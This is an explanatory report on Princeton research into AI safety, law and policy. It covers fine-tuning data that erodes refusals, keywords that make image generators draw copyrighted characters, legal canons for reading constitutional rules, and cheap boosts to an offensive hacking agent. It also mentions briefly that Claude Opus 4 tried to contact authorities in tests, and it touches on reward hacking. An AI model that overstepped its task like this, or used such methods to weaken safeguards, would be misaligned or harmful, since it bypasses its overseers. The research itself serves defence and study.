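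Similarity to harmful data alone did not predict damage. When the gradient method compared examples only with harmful ones, the 100 Alpaca examples it ranked least similar did as much damage as the most similar. The ranking worked once the method also measured distance from safe refusals, and the bottom 100 then led to harmful replies only 3.8% of the time. The cheaper method, based on internal representation, ranked a set of school maths problems in reverse order.

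Developers could use the gradient ranking to choose safer data. The 100 maths problems it ranked safest led to harmful replies 19.4% of the time, compared with 41.0% for 100 random problems, and the model's accuracy was only slightly lower (19.2% against 21.0%). But results varied a lot between runs. Examples chosen with Llama 2 also weakened Llama 3 and Gemma models, though by less. These were all small models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

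Luxi He and Chen also used training data to explain a copyright problem. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether image generators would draw 50 well-known characters without being given their names. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to get Nintendo's Mario. The most effective keywords were those that often appeared beside a character's name in LAION, a large collection of captioned images. In one model, prompts with the names produced about 30 recognisable characters. Rewriting the prompts, as OpenAI's DALL·E does, cut that to 14, and combining this with telling the model what to avoid cut it to about 4. GPT-4V judged, with 82.5% accuracy, whether a character was recognisable, which is only part of what a court would consider.

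### Written rules and the law

Some developers train models on written principles. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a rule picked at random from a list. A model then judges which of two answers follows a rule better, and those judgments train the final system. If models interpret the same rule differently, that difference affects the training.

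He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compared this process with the American legal system, likening writing the rules to legislation, judging answers to the work of a court, and training to enforcement. To limit disagreement about what a legal rule means, agencies spell out vague statutes, courts follow earlier decisions, and judges use canons (standard principles for reading a legal text). AI training has few such methods. Chen and Henderson worked on the paper with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. It appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026, according to Luxi He's publication list.

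The team adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution and took real chatbot conversations from a collection called WildChat. Five open-weight models judged whether each reply obeyed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. To measure the disagreement, the team used entropy:

$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of judges that answer $y$, where $y$ is yes or no. Entropy is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

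For the first remedy, the team gave all five models the same interpretive canon. They adapted twelve canons from a legal handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner and tested each on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations.

| What the reply must do | Entropy, no canon | Lowest entropy | Canon that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Whatever a list leaves out, it excludes |
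| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Every word adds meaning |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Whatever a list leaves out, it excludes |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Follow the rule's purpose (tied with reading its parts as compatible) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | Read the parts as compatible |

No single canon worked best in every case. For the rule on human control, two of the twelve left slightly more disagreement than giving no canon.

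The second remedy was to rewrite the rules, as an agency might clarify a statute. One model judged conversations under each of the twelve canons, which gave twelve readings of every rule. A smaller model proposed new wording and received a reward when the readings agreed and the text stayed close to the original. Average entropy for the five rewritten rules fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

One of the rules shows both the problem and the limits of the solution. In its constitution, Anthropic asked for the response that was "less risky for humanity in the long run", which the team turned into "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity." Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe and gets a good one. Someone reading the rule literally might say the reply breaks it by doing nothing to minimise those risks, while someone considering its purpose would probably accept the reply because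 the recipe poses no such risk.

If the user wants help faking the results of a clinical trial, refusing seems to satisfy the rule, but so might reporting the user to the regulator. In a CITP blog summary of their paper *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues offered this rule as a possible reason why Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried to contact the authorities in Anthropic's tests. They were more careful in the paper itself, where they said that a causal link was hard to draw.

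The best rewrite required the model to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity", and entropy fell from 0.337 to 0.016. The judges agreed much more, but entropy doesn't measure what they agreed on. It would be just as low if they had found in all twelve readings that the soup recipe broke the rule. The new wording also leaves open whether to report the fraudster. A simpler method, prompting a model for rewrites without training it, changed the same rule to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges could easily agree on whether a reply contained a song, but the original rule was about something else.

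Seven people checked whether the rewrites had kept their meaning. Most accepted all five from a model trained on the whole group of rules, but they rejected four of the five from prompting alone. Even an accepted rewrite changed a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture into a duty not to "promote or condone" it, which no longer requires speaking against torture. Most conversations never mention torture, so nearly every reply obeys the new version, which probably accounts for some of the new agreement.

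### How far the legal analogy holds

The results support part of the comparison with law. Models apply the same words differently, the five tested here tended by default to read rules broadly, and a shared instruction about how to read them often made their readings more similar. It is less clear whether the instruction has to come from law. The experiment compared twelve canons against no guidance but did not test an equally detailed instruction from outside the law, so any common guidance might have helped.

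The paper's own figures raise a second doubt. The five models disagreed more about the equality rule than about any other, yet when a single model read it under different canons, its readings were among the most stable for the 56 rules. The torture rule showed the opposite pattern, with little disagreement between models and a lot between canons. If the models disagreed because they read rules as different kinds of judge would, the rules they disagreed about most should have been similar to those whose readings changed most between canons.

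Anthropic had also written its rules for choosing the better of two answers, but the team adapted them to judge a single answer. A rule about equality may not favor either of two soup recipes, but if every reply must "clearly recognize" equality, it is unclear whether a soup recipe complies. The figure of 20 rules out of 56 therefore describes the adapted rules, and may overstate how much judges would disagree in Anthropic's training.

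The tests also left out much of what makes courts consistent. The models judged one rule at a time, so the tests did not cover conflicts between rules, and they answered yes or no without giving reasons that a later judge could follow or an appeal court could reverse. The researchers accept that consistency doesn't guarantee a rule means what its writer intended. In a short conference version, *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that developers need to build institutions around the rules as well as improve the wording. Their evidence so far concerns the wording of rules and the instructions for reading them. Henderson and Cuéllar returned to the wider subject with Kolt, Caputo and colleagues in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), without Chen or Luxi He.

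Mittal joined Chen and Henderson on *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which combined law with a principle from computer security. The paper argued for "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. Older voice assistants turned speech into text first, so the language model never received the speaker's voice. Newer ones process the sound directly. In the team's tests, GPT-4o often identified public figures by voice, even from clips whose words did not reveal who was speaking. It also recommended promotion for 65% of male voices and 35% of female voices saying the same sentence, although the test used only 43 voices and some variations showed little or no bias. The researchers noted that voice identification could fall under privacy laws such as Illinois's, and that many uses don't need the sound. *No More,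 No Less* (2026) extends least privilege to language models in general by limiting which of a model's internal computations a request can reach.

### What PLI supplied

Luxi He, Xia and Henderson gave PLI as their affiliation on the harmless-data paper. Its acknowledgements thank a Princeton alignment reading group, whose members included Mittal, Qi and Xie, and list a university fellowship for Luxi He, but they don't mention money, computing or staff from PLI. The acknowledgements in the SORRY-Bench and copyright papers don't mention PLI at all. The SORRY-Bench paper lists federal grants, company awards, student fellowships and an Open Philanthropy fellowship for Henderson, and the copyright paper lists fellowships and a grant from Princeton's engineering school.

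PLI may still have helped, since researchers don't always credit a university cluster. The only hardware mentioned in the SORRY-Bench paper is an Nvidia A100, which the team used to time its small graders. The A100 is an older processor than the university's H100s, which suggests the team used a different cluster, but this is evidence only about the grading. The papers show that some of these researchers shared a PLI affiliation, but not whether PLI paid for any of the work, ran the experiments on its machines or lent its postdoctoral researchers.

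## Policy and legal work with the Center for Information Technology Policy

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges support from both PLI and CITP but doesn't specify what either provided. Chen and Narayanan are among the 25 authors. Henderson and Mittal are listed last and are two of the four corresponding authors. The group wanted to clarify the words "safety" and "security" before governments wrote them into policy, and ran no experiments for the paper.

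They used "safety" to mean preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, and "security" to mean protecting the system itself from people who want to exploit it, for example by corrupting its training data or extracting private records. The two fields have tended to use different threat models (who the attacker is, what they can do and what needs protecting). Safety researchers have mostly studied accidents, which involve no attacker, while security researchers assume an attacker who adapts.

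That changes what counts as a good result. Let $L(\theta,x)$ be the harm that a model with parameters $\theta$ does when it receives input $x$. Someone trying to prevent accidents wants low average harm over $D$, the inputs that people ordinarily send:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[L(\theta,x)]$$

Someone defending against attackers wants the worst case to be tolerable over $A$, everything an attacker could send:

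$$\min_\theta\;\max_{x\in A}\;L(\theta,x)$$

A fault that ordinary users trigger once in a million requests hardly affects the average failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time. Qi and colleagues noted that developers train refusals by reducing average failures on a fixed collection of harmful requests. The chatbots in the experiments with Mittal's group did well on average but badly against attackers.

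The distinction also offers an answer to critics who doubted that jailbreaks matter and pointed out that a jailbroken chatbot's bomb-making advice was naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues accepted that the harm from existing models was moderate, but argued that a breakable guardrail is itself a security failure, and that studying it early would help when models became more dangerous. This is probably the best defence of the group's attack experiments, though it assumes that guardrails inside the model will still be an important protection by then.

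The two aims lead to different advice on watermarking. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise AI-generated text or images. Most people who share such material aren't trying to disguise it, so a watermark helps readers on average, and someone concerned with accidental harm would add one. But a determined forger can alter the text until the pattern disappears, and for any watermarked document there is an unmarked one with the same meaning. A security specialist would therefore advise against relying on watermarks to catch deliberate deception. The authors thought policymakers were writing rules suited to reducing accidental harm and expecting them to work against deliberate deception.

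Agencies can also leave a gap by planning only for safety or only for security. American makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make them consider cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on attackers. Translation adds to the difficulty because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both ideas. The paper recommends that policymakers name both aims, whichever definitions they prefer. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise calls for one risk framework that covers both.

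### Comparing open models with what already exists

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed assessing the marginal risk of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. For instance, a language model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but it may add little risk if the same information is available through a web search. So showing that anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals doesn't settle whether a government should restrict its release.

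Sayash Kapoor, then a graduate student at Princeton, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford were equal lead authors. Narayanan is listed last of the 25 authors, where computer scientists usually put a senior researcher who guided the work. Henderson is listed in the middle, and Mittal and Chen are not on the paper. The approach therefore seems to come more from Narayanan and Kapoor than from the POLARIS Lab.

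Their assessment has six steps. The table shows how they applied it to two kinds of misuse in February 2024.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate their search | People target acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping were common, and one bot had made over 100,000 images |
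| Existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts can make images of a chosen person, with documented harm |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, though authorities can act against specialised models and the spread of images |
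| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools | Models already released will stay in use |

They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They pointed out that these gaps made the studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but didn't make them wrong.

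The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Its conclusion about software flaws also needs revisiting, because the authors assumed that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, and models have become much more capable since early 2024. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Even a good comparison on release day would miss capabilities that people later add by fine-tuning.

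### Protection for outside testers

All of these assessments need people outside the companies to test models, and many companies' terms of service forbid the tests. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) described how these terms discouraged research. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, whom Midjourney suspended repeatedly after he showed that its image generator reproduced existing work. Henderson is the last of the 23 authors and Narayanan is third from last. The paper's examples of useful outside research include Qi's 2023 fine-tuning attack, so Henderson was also arguing to protect the kind of work his own group did.

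Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. The legal one was a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow set rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, a company might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. Meta and Anthropic already offered some protection for traditional security research, but reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. The researchers did not want companies to make that decision alone.

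The technical commitment was to avoid suspending researchers' accounts. To do this, a company has to distinguish researchers from criminals when both send it harmful requests. The authors suggested that universities or a government research programme could approve researchers in advance. Failing that, companies could offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, and usually wait around 90 days before publishing details.

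The legal promise gives little help to criminals who pose as researchers, because it protects only people who can show afterwards that they kept to the rules, and it doesn't cover criminal charges. The authors wanted governments to address those charges through guidance or legislation. Their evidence that fear was holding research back came mainly from conversations among themselves and colleagues. They acknowledged that these conversations left out people who had been deterred entirely, so they can't show how much research was lost.

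Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous. A year later, in CITP's *Comments of Researchers at Princeton University* (2025), a response to the federal government's AI research plan, Princeton researchers suggested a publicly funded resource for testing companies' models, partly to ease researchers' concerns about legal challenges. They also asked for investment in open models and in helping organisations adopt AI, and repeated the case for comparing open models with existing technology. The 12 signatories included Narayanan and Kapoor but not Henderson, Mittal or Chen, so the comment is evidence of CITP's priorities but not of the lab's.

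### Whether safety belongs to the model

Also in March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in which they questioned the effort going into making models themselves safe. They criticized, among others, researchers "frantically trying to fix the brittleness of model alignment techniques". Several of Henderson's and Mittal's students were working on that problem.

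Their main example was phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email might say only that a project deadline is near and ask the reader to open a document. Nothing in that text is malicious, because the danger is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To refuse to write phishing emails, a model would also have to refuse to write many ordinary ones. Similarly, a would-be bioterrorist could ask questions that any biologist might ask, and a student's homework question looks like anyone else's.

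They concluded from this that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites work whether a person or a model wrote the message. The company running a model can also look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals much more about the user's purpose than a single request does. The authors made exceptions for material that is harmful whatever its use, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images, and they didn't regard aligning models as useless.

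Henderson and Mittal could accept much of this. Both sides think current refusals won't stop a determined attacker, and two months after the essay Narayanan co-authored the safety and security paper, which argues for defending guardrails. They differ over what a better guardrail would achieve. If deeper safety alignment worked perfectly and no jailbreak or fine-tuning could undo it, the model would refuse every openly harmful request, but it would still write the email about the deadline. An email scanner, however, does nothing about someone who wants instructions for a weapon. How much effort to put into each defence depends on which kind of request leads to more harm, and neither side has measured that.

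Open-weight models make the choice harder because one of the outside defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, reviewing an account's past requests, is unavailable for them. This strengthens the case for durable safeguards, if anyone can build them, but it also makes email scanners and similar protections more important while nobody can. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

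The essay was also mainly about misuse by people. Narayanan and Kapoor thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its goal without doing what its designers wanted. Henderson later planned to study that kind of failure in agents that pursue badly specified rewards, so the two programmes differ more in subject than in opinion.

Narayanan has kept the same emphasis since. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected treating it as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit research organisation that will study how quickly AI spreads, what slows its effects, and whether AI could come to improve itself. They favoured a range of defences "of which alignment is only one part", and wanted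 to make resilience central, by which they meant society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm. This is compatible with Henderson and Mittal's research, but Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence, so they would presumably fund work on resilience first.

### What an attacker could add for $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study from Henderson's lab, borrows from both approaches. It examines how much an attacker with a fixed amount of computing could improve an AI agent's hacking ability. Companies usually test an agent more or less as it is, but a real attacker would try to improve it, so the study treated the agent as a starting point.

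The researchers tested an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on security puzzles in which it has to find a hidden piece of text. The main comparison used 36 puzzles from a competition for high school students. An attacker could give the agent more attempts or more steps in each attempt, let it revise its instructions after a failure, train it on its own successes, or have it redesign the way it works. The attacker got no help from human experts or stronger models. The budget was eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, which cost less than $36.

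The unmodified agent solved an average of 58% of the puzzles in a single attempt. Revising the instructions after each failure was the best method within the budget. It raised performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline, which would put it above 80%. Training also helped, even though the agent had only 33 of its own successful attempts to learn from.

Much depends on whether the attacker can try again. For repeated attempts, the team estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent has solved a puzzle in $c$ of $n$ recorded runs, the estimate is:

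$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 runs has a 25% chance of success with one attempt and an 84% chance with five. Someone studying a program on their own computer can keep trying and can tell at once when an attempt has worked, unlike someone attacking a login page that locks after a few failures. The cheapest improvements mostly needed retries, so the 40% gain for $36 doesn't necessarily apply to every kind of attack. The researchers recommended assessing the two situations separately.

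This comes close to the testing that Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for, in which red teams give early warning of what attackers could do. Narayanan commented on a draft, and Wei and colleagues cited the work on marginal risk to explain why they ruled out outside help, which would have made it harder to tell what the model itself contributed. But they carried out only part of a marginal risk assessment, because they compared the improved agent with the original one, not with the tools hackers already had, and didn't include a defender. The study is good evidence that testing an unmodified agent underestimates what it can do, but much weaker evidence about how much damage would follow.

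The fixed budget also had a legal purpose. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed, would have covered versions of a model fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing. American courts may also ask which modifications a developer should have foreseen, and testing which modifications are possible for $36 would help answer that.

### Nuclear secrets and the limits of legal argument

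Henderson has also written about existing law. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, a CITP blog post from autumn 2025, Kylie Zhang and Henderson considered what would happen if a model could explain how to build a nuclear weapon. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if someone works it out from public sources. In 1979 a court used the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had put together from interviews and public material.

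Zhang, a master's student, and Henderson reasoned that a model's answer could be secret in the same way. The law might apply only to the answers if the model is closed, because the company can filter them, but the parameters of an open-weight model might also be secret, because anyone could extract the information. The legal position would then depend partly on whether safeguards survive retraining, which Henderson and Mittal tested in their durability experiments.

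They also warned that the federal law might override state laws on the same subject, including parts of bills like SB 1047. They wanted the federal government to set clear thresholds and a process for testing models before release. But they ended by doubting whether restricting information was the right approach. If ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, they suggested, policy should perhaps focus on later steps. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument about bioweapons.

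Argument alone can show that the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state laws, or that a model has no access to the web page behind a phishing link. It can also show that a study lacks a comparison its conclusion depends on, as the marginal risk paper did. Argument is less reliable for predicting what a court would do. Zhang and Henderson saw a high chance of liability for a model that revealed nuclear weapons information, but they relied heavily on one preliminary ruling that doesn't bind other courts. Legal analysis also can't establish whether a particular model contains the information needed to build a bomb.

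In July 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems for nuclear risks, as Jacobs's office announced in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported that the tests would take place in the department's national laboratories before a system's public release. A university group could hardly do this work, since a correct answer from the model might be a secret that the researchers had no right to hold.
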